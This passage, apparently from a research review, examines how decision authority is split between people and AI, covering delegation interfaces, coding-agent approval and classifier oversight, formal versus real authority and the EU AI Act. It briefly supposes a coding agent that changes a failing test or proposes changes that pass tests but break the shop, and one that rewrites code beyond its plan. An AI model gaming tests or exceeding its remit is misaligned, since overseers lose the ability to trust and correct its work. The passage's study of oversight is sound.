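The developer has authority at the top and bottom of this hierarchy, and the agent has it in between. Someone classifying this team with a single value would probably write "high-level" and leave out the 5% limit. That limit may be the developer's best protection, because a bad release would reach only one customer in twenty.

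Decisions at one level restrict the levels below, but a lower-level decision can also settle a higher-level question. If the developer had asked only for codes that "work until they expire", the agent would have had to choose between "before" and "before or on" in the date check. That choice settles a business question, whether a code dated 31 October works on 31 October. A person who wants authority over goals therefore has to state them precisely or look at some of the details.

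A level of automation doesn't specify the level of detail at which authority is held. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller describes such a level as a label for a range of fairly similar relationships between people and machines. On the 1978 scale, an agent that acts only with approval is at level 5 whether the developer approves one plan or forty separate commands.

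### Two meanings of granularity

The National Academies discuss granularity of control, or how specific a person's input has to be. Zhang and colleagues discuss something closer to granularity of authority, or the level of decision that a party may make. The two often go together, since someone who steers a drone by hand usually also decides where it goes.

A person's input can be far more or less detailed than their authority. A drone operator may have to enter twenty waypoints, with heights and speeds, for a route that headquarters has fixed. Her input is extremely specific, but she decides almost nothing. A developer whose agent asks for approval before every command answers with a single keystroke, yet she has authority over each command. She can only block commands, though, because a "no" doesn't tell the agent what to do instead.

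Zhang and colleagues make the two meanings harder to keep apart because they distinguish agency from control by tying agency to high-level guidance. Under that distinction, fine-grained agency looks much like control. An illustrator who picks the exact blue of a sky both settles a detail and moves a slider. One way to separate the two is to ask whether she chose the blue herself. If a client had prescribed it, she would move the same slider without any authority over the colour.

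Readers also mistake the direction of the scale. The National Academies call broad instructions "low" granularity, so when they predict that AI will probably operate at much lower levels of granularity, they mean that people will give broader instructions, not more detailed ones.

### Four forms of control

The National Academies use the same four forms of control as the U.S. Air Force. The examples in this table, for a drone that inspects a bridge, are invented.

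| Form | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Manual | Steers the drone and points the camera |
| Programmable | Enters the route, height, speed and camera settings |
| Playbook | Calls a preset behaviour, "inspect bridge", and marks the bridge on a map |
| Goal-based | Asks for photographs that would show any cracks |

Programmable control can take a lot of work because the operator has to set up the automation again when conditions change. If the wind rises, she may need to enter a new height and speed. Playbook and goal-based control should save her this effort, but the National Academies warn that they could make her less aware of what is going on. More tasks queue up while the machine works, and she may be less likely to notice when she needs to intervene.

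The form of control doesn't determine the operator's authority. Under goal-based control, she might be allowed to reject any photograph and order another flight, or she might have to accept whatever photographs come back.

### What a play leaves open

Playbook control imitates a sports team, in which the coach calls a play and the players work out the details. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller describes a prototype for planning missions with uncrewed combat aircraft. The supervisor first chooses one of three plays, such as "Airfield Denial", an attack on an enemy airfield.

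| Decision | Who settles it |
|---|---|
| Which play to use | The supervisor |
| Target, home base, staging point and rendezvous point | The supervisor |
| Which aircraft to send | The supervisor, or the planning software if she leaves it open |
| Whether to approach in formation or dispersed | The supervisor, or the planning software if she leaves it open |
| Waypoints and altitude limits | The supervisor, or the planning software if she leaves them open |
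| That the mission has an approach, an attack and a departure | The designers, who built this into the play |

Once the supervisor has supplied the four required points, she can press "Finish Plan" and let the software complete everything else. She can also continue down the hierarchy to the most basic actions the aircraft can perform. In an extreme case, five selections (presumably the play and the four points) are enough for a workable plan involving several aircraft. If she asks for something impossible, such as reaching a target beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the software reports that it can't produce a plan.

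In Playbook, the supervisor chooses the level of detail each time she delegates. Miller writes that delegation defines a "window of control authority" within which the subordinate may act, and the supervisor can make this window larger or smaller. Recording the range of levels she can choose from, and the level she chose for a particular mission, would be more accurate than recording Playbook as simply "high-level", which would miss the main point of the design.

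Miller lists five ways to delegate. A supervisor can give a goal, a plan, things to avoid, things to include, or a policy, which states in advance how good or bad various outcomes would be. The prototype supports only plans and things to include. The difference between a goal and a plan is especially important for authority. A subordinate given a goal should achieve it by any means available, while one given a plan should follow it whatever the outcome.

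At the online shop, "patch the date check" is a plan and "make the discount codes work" is a goal. If the fault is in the payment system, an agent given the plan will patch a working date check. An agent given the goal may find the fault, but it may also rewrite the checkout to repair it. The developer could limit this by also telling the agent what to avoid, such as any change to the payment code.

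A play also depends on both sides knowing what it contains. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argue that delegation requires a hierarchical model of the task that supervisor and subordinates share. A supervisor can order an airfield mission with a play's name and four points because the software already has a list of the mission's parts. An agent told to "fix the discount codes" usually has no such list. The developer may think the instruction obviously excludes changing a failing test, while the agent changes the test as an ordinary part of the repair. They would then disagree about how far the agent's authority went, even though both understood the goal.

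### Do plays reduce the operator's work?

The National Academies report that Playbook delegation reduces workload, even in unpredictable conditions. They cite *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) for the claim about unpredictable conditions, but its results are less favourable on this point. In its experiments, people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the interface, they could call plays, steer the robots by setting waypoints, or do both.

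Delegation helped people win more often and faster when they couldn't predict whether the opponents would attack or defend. People did best when they could mix plays with manual control, but they reported a slightly higher workload. Another experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract the commands could be and whether a play could apply to several robots at once. The flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but not with eight.

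This is good evidence that plays can improve performance, but it is rather poor evidence that they save effort. An operator who can work at several levels of detail has to keep choosing between them, which may explain the extra workload. Furukawa (2005), who took part in the capture-the-flag research, also treats flexibility and mental workload as a trade-off in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*.

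Other experiments give stronger evidence that Playbook reduces workload. Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, cite several in which it did so compared with manual control or with automation for one drone at a time. In their own experiment, six pairs of young men shared a pool of simulated drones and searched two neighbouring areas for targets. They worked by hand, with tools for managing the drones' cameras, or with plays. Accuracy and overall score were highest with plays.

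The experiment had only twelve participants, all of whom played video games for at least ten hours a week. A larger problem is that the plays automated both the flying and the cameras, so the operators gave less detailed instructions and had more help. The experiment can't show which of these changes improved their scores. Separating the two would be hard in any experiment, because a machine has to do more by itself whenever a person specifies less.

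Plays may also fit the situation badly. According to the National Academies, Playbook delegation reduces workload even in conditions for which nobody designed the plays. But low workload doesn't show that operators are handling those conditions well, since an operator who hasn't noticed that a play is unsuitable also has little to do. It would be more useful to know how often operators notice the problem and take over. The capture-the-flag results suggest that operators should have manual control available in those cases.

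### Sentences or paragraphs

Granularity also matters in writing, where a tool can propose a few words or a whole passage. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Golub and Molaei, 2024), 131 people each wrote short argumentative texts without AI, with suggestions for the next sentence, and with suggestions for the next paragraph, in varying order.

Sentence suggestions did not significantly improve writing quality or speed. Paragraph suggestions significantly improved both, especially for people who didn't write regularly or were less comfortable with technology. The tools did not add a significant mental burden, but people felt moderately less ownership of their texts and less satisfaction with them.

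The writers may have gained simply from having more help, since a paragraph contains more of the AI's writing than a sentence does, so the result doesn't show that giving up authority over individual sentences helped them. They also felt less ownership of the text, even though they could presumably refuse any suggestion. If they could, having the final say over a text was not enough to make it feel like their own.

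Language models have improved a great deal since early 2024, so sentence suggestions might help more today. Better models seem less likely to restore the feeling of ownership, because a better suggestion leaves the writer with less to change.

### Approving each action or supervising the session

Studies of coding agents have much larger samples, although many of the figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agent Claude Code and benefits if people are comfortable letting it work alone. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution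 decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

These figures fit the hierarchy of goal, plan, step and parameter well, but they depend on how Anthropic separated planning from execution. For example, Anthropic counts the choice of programming language as execution, while many teams would consider it part of the plan. The figures also show who made each decision, not who had the right to make it. A user who watches the agent choose a file and says nothing may still have had the right to object.

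The same study shows that precise instructions don't have to be fine-grained. A request from a novice led to about 5 actions by the agent, and a request from an expert led to about 12. The model rated expertise partly by how precisely users framed their directions, so experts apparently said more clearly what they wanted and then let the agent do more before the next request. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often. But the model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so it may have rated sessions as successful because the users sounded competent.

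Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code when its default was to ask for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Meanwhile, interruptions rose from 5% of the agent's turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the work that the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

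Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they oversee the work rather than stopped overseeing it. This is plausible, since a user who approves each action can refuse the next one and rarely needs to interrupt. But nine interruptions in a hundred turns is not many, and the later study found about 10 actions per turn, which would mean roughly one interruption for every 110 actions. The interruption rate alone can't show whether experienced users are watching closely and finding little wrong or looking at the screen only now and then. People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who kept using the product, so some of the difference may come from the kind of people they are rather than from their experience.

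The agent's own questions are often about the plan. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and seeking approval or confirmation for an action in 11%. Supervision of single actions seems to become less common as the work gets more complicated. Among customers who build their own software on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step is less practical when there are more steps.

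People also treat a plan differently from a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its requests to perform a single action. Users may not be reading plans more carefully, since most single actions are routine and a plan contains more to disagree with. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the company showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Testers blocked it about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but this wouldn't explain why the rate fell.

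By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had already avoided some of these requests by writing a rule that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered everything written in a programming language such as Python. A Python program can do almost anything the user can do, including deleting files, so a user who writes such a rule has in effect handed over authority at the level of steps, even though the settings list only a single exception for one tool.

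In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several of its plans so that its agent no longer asks the user to approve each action. A separate classifier now checks the agent's actions and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Authority is still held at the level of single actions, but software usually exercises it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

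### Is finer control worth the attention?

More detailed control can give a person more agency. The date check shows that a detail may determine what the software does for customers, and a sensible plan can also be carried out with a disastrous command. For example, an agent told to "clear out the old test data" might run the deletion on the live database. Someone who had approved only the plan would have no chance to stop it.

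But approving every action doesn't guarantee authority over the plan. The developer could accept forty reasonable edits and then discover that the agent has rewritten the whole checkout. She would have needed to see the plan to object to it. Control over individual actions adds to her authority only if she also keeps her say in higher-level decisions.

Controlling each action also takes time. A typical session in Anthropic's data has about four turns of about 10 actions each, or 40 actions in total. If the developer has ten minutes for supervision, she can spend 15 seconds on each action, or she can spend four minutes on the plan and two minutes on each of the three actions most likely to damage the shop. She would formally control less in the second case, but she would probably catch more of the mistakes that matter. Similarly, in the capture-the-flag experiments, the flexible interfaces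 stopped being an advantage when people had eight robots to look after.

Perhaps only a few actions need her attention. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions on its customers' systems were irreversible, or about one for every three sessions of 40 actions. The estimate comes from a model that couldn't see everything those systems did, and some reversible actions also do serious harm before anyone reverses them. Even so, reviewing the plan and a few dangerous actions seems a much better use of ten minutes than approving everything. But something has to pick out the dangerous actions, and if the agent or a classifier does this, the developer has authority only over the details it flags.

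## Does the party with the last word actually decide?

Suppose the online shop's agent proposes a thousand releases in a year. Each needs the developer's approval, and she approves 998. The shop is human-centric on Zhang and colleagues' locus dimension because she keeps the ultimate authority. But a script that approved everything would have sent customers the same 998 releases plus the two she didn't approve. Any classification by locus is open to this objection, because a person can keep the right to decide while losing almost all influence over what happens.

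*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites work in which algorithmic advice made operators complacent and worsened their judgement, even though they still had formal authority. Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

### Formal and real authority

Economists noticed the same gap in organisations made up entirely of people. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a board they barely control, and top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

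In their model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose among projects that look identical at first, and at least one is so bad that neither would pick at random. Each can investigate, with some effort, and learns either what every project is worth or nothing. If the boss finds out, she picks her favourite, whatever the subordinate suggests. If only the subordinate finds out, she accepts his proposal, because their interests partly overlap and she would otherwise have to guess or do nothing. In that case, he has real authority without any formal authority.

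Suppose the developer investigates well enough to know the best repair herself for 10% of faults, and the agent independently knows it for 90%. She actually decides the repair for 10% of faults and the agent decides it for 81%, though the approval log would record every decision as hers. For the remaining 9%, neither knows the best repair and nothing happens.

According to Aghion and Tirole, a subordinate gains real authority when the boss has too much to look into, when decisions are urgent, and when several superiors have to agree before overruling the subordinate. A coding agent can overload its supervisor just by working fast.

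Rubber-stamping makes sense only if the proposer knows more than the approver and has roughly the same goals. A developer may not know whether a new agent meets either condition. If the agent was rewarded in training for passing tests, it may propose changes that pass the tests but still break the shop.

### Why an organisation might not let a better AI decide

If the AI is better informed, it might seem simplest to give it the formal authority as well. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the older model to show how this can backfire. They assume that:

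- The organisation gives the last word to a person or an AI, and the person then chooses how hard to investigate.
- Investigating harder gives her a better chance of learning what the options are worth, but costs her more effort.
- The AI learns this with a fixed probability, at no extra cost, and proposes what is best for the organisation.
- The party without the last word can report what it has found, and the other party can check the report.
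- If neither has found anything, they choose a neutral option worth nothing.

The person's preferences differ somewhat from the organisation's. For example, a lorry driver might want a route through a friend's town. The model doesn't include her pay, so she investigates only because she cares which option is chosen.

The numbers in this example are invented. The organisation values its favourite option at 100 and the person's favourite at 90. The person values her own favourite at 0.8 and the organisation's at 0.4. Investigating enough to find out with probability e reduces her payoff by e²/2, so she chooses e equal to her expected gain from finding out. The AI finds out 60% of the time.

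If she has the last word, finding out gets her 0.8. If she finds nothing, she takes the AI's proposal when there is one, and this gets her 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 on average. Her gain from finding out is 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56, so she finds out 56% of the time. If the AI has the last word, her findings matter only in the 40% of cases where the AI has found nothing. Her gain is then 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so she finds out 32% of the time.

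The organisation's expected payoffs are

person decides: 0.56 × 90 + 0.44 × 0.6 × 100 = 76.8

AI decides: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0.32 × 90 = 71.5

| Arrangement | How often the person finds out | Payoff to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 72.0 |
| The person decides, with the AI's advice | 56% | 76.8 |
| The AI decides, with the person's advice | 32% | 71.5 |
| The AI decides, and she somehow works as hard as before | 56% | 80.2 |

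The AI finds out more often than she does and chooses better for the organisation, but the organisation should still leave the decision to her. The last row shows that the only problem with giving the AI the last word is the effect on her effort. Athey and colleagues describe this as a temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". With these numbers, the AI should get the last word only if it finds out more than 87.5% of the time.

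Her effort also falls when she keeps the last word, from 80% without an AI to 56% with one, because she can fall back on its proposal. In 26% of cases she has found nothing and accepts what the AI proposes. A weak AI can be worse for the organisation than none. If the AI found out only 20% of the time, the organisation would get 70.4 with her in charge, compared with 72 without an AI.

Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may do better to use a less reliable AI than it could, or even one biased against its staff's preferences (an "antagonistic AI"), so that staff investigate for themselves. This advice depends heavily on the assumption that staff never leave, even if the AI frustrates them.

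The model is theoretical, but some evidence suggests that people check AI advice more carefully when they have a reason to. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), financial stakes appear to have made people more likely to override AI advice, and more accurate when they received it. This supports the idea that people make more effort when they have an incentive, but it doesn't show that having the last word is enough of an incentive, which is the part of the model that matters most here.

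### How to measure real authority

The easiest measure is the override rate, or how often a person rejects or changes what the AI proposes. Users of Claude Code, for example, rarely reject its requests to perform a single action. But a rate can be low because the person isn't reviewing the proposals, or because she reviews them and agrees. The agent may also have learned what she refuses and stopped proposing it, in which case she influences its proposals even though she rarely overrides them.

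Studies of judges show how hard it is to distinguish agreement from deference. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges in the first randomised trial followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Analyses of the trial nevertheless reported a null result. The judges may have made many of the same decisions without the tool, although changes that cancel out could also produce a null result. In several other studies in the review, judges often overrode the recommendations.

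One way to distinguish following advice from already agreeing with it is to record what people think before they see the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) takes only the cases where people first disagreed with the advice and counts how often they accepted it, separately for right and wrong advice. A judge who already agreed with the algorithm is therefore not counted as having followed it.

Researchers can also vary the advice and measure how much the decisions change. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions chose a portfolio, received either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI, and could then revise their choice. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into their final portfolios. The employees had all the formal authority, but the AI had a substantial share of the real authority over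 how much risk they took. The shop's approval log could not show this kind of influence because it records only a yes or a no.

#### Do people override the right things?

The override rate also doesn't measure whether the overrides are correct. Suppose ten of the shop's next hundred releases are faulty, and two reviewers each block five releases. If one blocks five faulty releases and the other blocks five sound ones, they have the same override rate, but the second has let all ten faulty releases through.

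Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured whether the party with the last word actually decides. In their study, 240 people judged used-car prices and had the last word, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some of these percentages are calculated from the published results.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Advice that people overrode | 30.5% |
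| Right advice that people overrode | 28% |
| Wrong advice that people overrode | 39% |
| Final decisions that were right | 64% |
| Decisions that would have been right without people | 75% |

People were only slightly more likely to reject wrong advice than right advice. Because most of the advice was right, about two in three overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The participants clearly had real authority, because removing them would have changed almost a third of the decisions. It would also have improved accuracy by 11 percentage points.

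The experiment also shows that an interface can shift real authority without changing anyone's rights. The AI made one assessment of each car from its photographs and another from its specifications, and some participants saw both. When the two assessments agreed, these participants overrode 25% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% among those who saw just the overall verdict. Agreement was no evidence that the AI was right, because the researchers had made it equally accurate whether the assessments agreed or conflicted. Some authors treat such effects of presentation as a separate dimension.

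The same formal right can also give some people more actual control than it gives others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave an aircraft-identification task to cadets at the US Military Academy and to members of the public. On the easier images, where people could check the answer by eye, the cadets showed automation bias less than half as often as the public. Military training may explain this, but the two groups probably differ in other ways.

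#### What changes without the person?

The most direct test of the human's real authority is to see what would happen without her, and a team can often work this out from records. The shop could save every release the agent originally proposed and compare it with what customers received. If only the two blocked releases differ, the developer's direct influence was limited to those two decisions, and the team can examine what damage the blocked releases would have done.

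Whether removing the human would improve the results depends on the person. The review of judicial decisions describes a laboratory study in which people predicted better with algorithmic advice than without it, but still worse than the algorithm alone. It also reports that a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm. An average across all judges would hide this subset, whose removal could make the results worse.

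The paper test compares the final releases with the agent's proposals, so it misses everything that shaped the proposals. If the developer set the goal, forbade changes to the payment code and limited new releases to 5% of customers, she could have a good deal of real authority without ever blocking a release. An agent that leaves out the best repair has also influenced the decision, even if the developer chooses freely among the rest. To measure these influences, the team would have to vary the developer's instructions or the options she sees, much as the pension experiment varied the advice.

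Most of this evidence comes from short experiments, and there seems to be less from real workplaces. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centred work with technology and found only 14 with direct evidence on how organisations allocate decision authority.

### When the official account is out of date

Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, warns that leaders may go on describing a decision as human-led after the authority over it has shifted. He places human-AI arrangements on a spectrum with five positions:

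| Position | Who shapes the decision |
|---|---|
| Pure Human | People alone, because an AI would make the outcome worse |
| Centaur | A person frames the problem, directs the work and has final authority, with an AI's help |
| Co-equal | Either party can change the direction of the work |
| Minotaur | An AI drives the work, while people supervise, handle exceptions or carry the accountability |
| Pure AI | AI alone, because people would make the outcome worse |

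Jadad locates a decision on this spectrum by asking who frames the problem, generates the options, challenges them, redirects the work, decides, and answers for the result, so approval is only a small part of the assessment. In one of his Minotaur examples, an AI sets the default order in which a hospital sees patients, and clinicians have limited power to override it. An organisation can drift from Centaur to Minotaur as its AI improves and people challenge it less, even if job titles, committees and sign-offs stay the same. He writes that teams doing high-liability work sometimes hide an AI-led core "beneath a human sign-off sheet".

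This describes the shop well. The developer may have begun the year as a Centaur who disputed half the agent's plans and ended it approving 998 of its 1,000 releases, under the same rules. Jadad's questions would help a manager notice the change, but he doesn't show how common such drift is or give a threshold for when oversight has become ceremonial. The two ends of his spectrum also mix description with judgement. Pure AI covers only cases where human involvement would make the outcome worse, so a firm that lets an AI decide alone for no good reason has no obvious place on the spectrum.

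People can also come to see a machine as an authority when nobody has put it in charge. *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (2026), which uses Zhang and colleagues' three dimensions to describe authority in care, reports that participants were wary of systems that seemed to refine or reinterpret their stated wishes. Such a system could come across as an authority rather than a representative, even though people kept formal control.

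*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) points out that an organisation's rules can give a machine's outputs authority without the machine holding a role as a person would. If a bank requires staff to refuse every applicant below a certain score, the clerk who signs the refusal has little authority over it, even formally. A coder should then record the rule and who can change it, because the signature wrongly suggests that the clerk made the decision.

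### What the EU requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act tries to make oversight more than a signature. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Providers are the companies that develop a system or put their name on it, and deployers are the organisations that use it. The provider has to supply the system in a way that enables the overseer, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

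| What the overseer must be able to do | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it | Real authority |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Real authority |
| Interpret the output correctly | Real authority |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Formal authority |
| Intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure | Control |

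The article therefore covers both kinds of authority, but it guarantees formal authority more firmly. An overseer's power to override is much easier to check than their awareness, and the article doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers override the system or whether they are right to. A deployer whose overseer had all five abilities but approved everything might well comply, although a regulator could argue that such oversight is not "effective".

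*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that its awareness requirement will be difficult to enforce. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides how much time a reviewer has for each case. Another article of the Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to support them, but it sets no minimum review time.

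Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This comes closer to requiring real authority, because people must check the match. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

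None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

| System | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use or on the market by the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after that date |
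| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if their design has not changed |

An employer could therefore keep using a recruitment system from early 2027 for years without Article 14 applying to it, as long as nobody significantly changes its design.

### Why formal authority still matters

Formal authority helps settle who is answerable. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that meaningful human control gives a clear basis for allocating responsibility, but that responsibility becomes ambiguous if people give up control completely. They add that a human's choices must shape the outcome. If a doctor disputes an AI's diagnosis, for example, her correction has to take effect.

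Without that condition, a person with the last word can be blamed for a system they had little control over. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, quotes the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. If the shop were classified as human-led, a court would know from that label whom to question about a bad release, but not whether the developer had a fair chance of stopping it.

Appeals also require somebody with the power to reverse a decision. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports a suggestion that organisations planning their oversight look to the EU's data-protection law, which gives people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions. Someone who hears an appeal may have much more real authority than someone who approves decisions all day, because she has a single case to consider and a complaint explaining what might be wrong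 with the decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she is more likely to be informed, and therefore more likely to use her formal authority.

The same reasoning applies to rare cases. The developer's two blocked releases could have justified the whole year's work if each would have shut the shop for a day. But that holds only if she notices bad releases, and the shop can't tell from her 998 approvals how many she missed. The evidence from coding agents is discouraging, since most of Anthropic's paid testers let a clearly dangerous command through, especially after many requests. The shop could run a similar test by occasionally adding faulty releases to her queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching customers, and counting how many she stops.

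## Which other dimensions have been proposed?

In the used-car experiment, changing how the AI presented its advice affected how often people overrode its mistakes, even though locus, dynamics and granularity were the same for both interfaces. Several authors have proposed further dimensions that might capture such differences. A new dimension should distinguish two systems that the existing dimensions classify the same way, and the difference should matter for how people design the system, who is accountable for its decisions or what results it gets.

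Systems differ in the colour of their approval buttons, but this rarely matters. Whether an AI only gives advice matters a great deal, but the locus dimension already covers it.

### Starting from one decision

Borchers and colleagues classify individual decisions instead of whole systems. Their Agency Allocation Framework has five steps. The team wants researchers to commit to their answers in advance, much as psychologists do when preregistering a study.

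| Step | What the researcher specifies |
|---|---|
| 1. Decision | Which decision is under study, and how it can be observed |
| 2. Decision-makers | Who takes part, and who may choose, veto or override |
| 3. Choice architecture | How the system presents the options, including defaults and constraints |
| 4. Evidence and accountability | What counts as evidence, what stays unobserved and who answers for errors |
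| 5. Evaluation horizon | Over what period to judge the consequences |

Their example is a student who gets stuck on a problem in tutoring software and has to decide what to do. She can ask for a hint, try another step, ask the tutor a question, wait for it to intervene, or give up. She might also ask a teacher or open a textbook, but the software doesn't show her those options. Each decision is small, but she makes so many of them that they can shape how much she relies on help.

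Several parties share the decision. The student makes the move, but the software determines when hints are available, how many attempts she gets, and whether she gets help without asking. A language model tutor may also determine whether she gets an explanation of the step or a question in return. Her teacher or school may limit how much help she can use.

The layout of the options affects how much of the decision a user makes. If a hint appears by default after repeated errors, accepting it is easiest, so the user decides less than if they had to request it. A researcher would record which options are visible, which ones stand out, and whether the user can refuse or delay help.

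The software logs hints, errors, response times and conversations. Researchers can't tell from these logs whether a student found the help intrusive or felt able to refuse it. A student who asks for many hints may be exploiting the software to get answers, using it sensibly or reacting to a tutor that is too directive. Borchers and colleagues want researchers to state which explanations are plausible, how to test them with the data, and who would be responsible under each. The designers would presumably bear more responsibility if the tutor was too directive.

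The period matters because a tutor can look successful over one lesson but less so over a year. Students may make fewer errors and finish more problems while getting less practice at judging when they need help. This loss of practice may mainly affect students who were already poor at regulating their own work.

Some steps do not yield a dimension. Specifying the decision establishes what the coder is classifying. This is worth doing under any scheme because authority can differ from one decision to another. For example, a student may choose her own hints but have no say over her courses. Listing who may choose, veto or override is a more detailed version of locus.

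The choice architecture does pass the test. Suppose two tutoring systems follow fixed rules and give the student the final say about each hint. In one, a hint appears after three errors unless she declines it, and in the other it appears only if she asks. Both systems have the same classification on Zhang and colleagues' three dimensions, but their students could develop very different habits. The 1978 scale records a similar difference between levels 5 and 6.

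Accountability also passes, because two companies can give their coding agents identical permissions but hold different people answerable for faults, such as the reviewer in one and the team's manager in the other. The choice of evidence and the evaluation horizon fail because they describe a study of the system rather than the system itself. A tutor is the same tutor whether researchers judge it after an hour or a year. Borchers and colleagues also put reversibility under this last step, but it is a property of the decision itself. An agent that may hide old customer records and one that may erase them can have the same locus, dynamics and granularity, but a team has much more reason to require approval before records are erased.

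### Deciding, carrying out and checking

A decision also has stages, which different parties may handle. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) divides corporate actions into a trigger, a decision and its execution, with an optional check after the decision, the execution or both. It calls this check "control", meaning boundaries and safeguards.

At each stage, agency can lie with the user, with the AI system or with both. An "orchestrator", who may be a person or an AI, assigns it. This gives a name to the party that Holter and El-Assady left out when they omitted the question of who assigns agency, and El-Assady is an author of both papers. The orchestrator considers what knowledge is available, whether the situation is routine, how severe the consequences are, how clear the goals are and how wide the range of solutions is. Marx and colleagues offer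 these rules:

| Agency | When to assign it |
|---|---|
| System | The AI has historical data and can predict from it, the task is routine and the consequences are forgiving |
| Mixed | The task is not routine and the consequences may be serious; the system may suggest a decision, but the user usually keeps authority over execution, directly or through a check |
| User | The goals are abstract, or the situation is new and the machine has no access to the relevant procedures, rules or facts |

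One case is a car factory that inspects paintwork. The arrival of a part is the trigger, judging the paint is the decision, and removing a faulty part or passing on a good one is the execution. The company has thousands of past examples and a mistake does little harm, so the orchestrator gives the whole sequence to the AI. When a new kind of part arrives, the AI still decides and executes, but a person checks.

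Their other case is choosing a site for a new factory after a geopolitical shock. The goal is clear, but the situation is new, there are many possible sites, and there is little tolerance for mistakes. If the company has written down its criteria in a form the AI can use, the AI could screen locations and challenge the user's reasoning. Marx and colleagues doubt that the AI could take over completely, partly because the process requires understanding subtle social norms.

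The rules don't cover a routine adjustment at a chemical plant that has plenty of past data but potentially catastrophic consequences. Marx and colleagues note that such high-stakes actions usually follow standard procedures with additional checks, but their rules don't specify whether a person or an AI should do the checking. The rules also assign the whole sequence at once in two of the three cases, so they use the stages less than the model allows.

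The timing of the check passes the test most clearly. Suppose an AI rejects car parts at two factories, and an inspector at each may overrule it. One inspector reviews each decision before a machine crushes the part, and the other reviews the day's decisions in the evening, after the rejected parts have been crushed. A coder who records only that authority is shared under fixed rules would describe both factories identically, but only the first inspector can save a good part that the AI rejected.

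Separating the decision from its execution adds less, because the four-function model of 2000 already assigns separate levels to choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers still find such a split useful. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) showed naval experts two designs for supervising a fleet of uncrewed boats, each with one level of automation throughout. The experts had no clear preference, so the designers combined the levels. The combined system gathers and interprets information largely by itself, ranks possible actions for the operator, and carries out routine manoeuvres without approval. The experts preferred different levels for different stages, but only four took part, two in evaluating the single-level designs and two in evaluating the combination.

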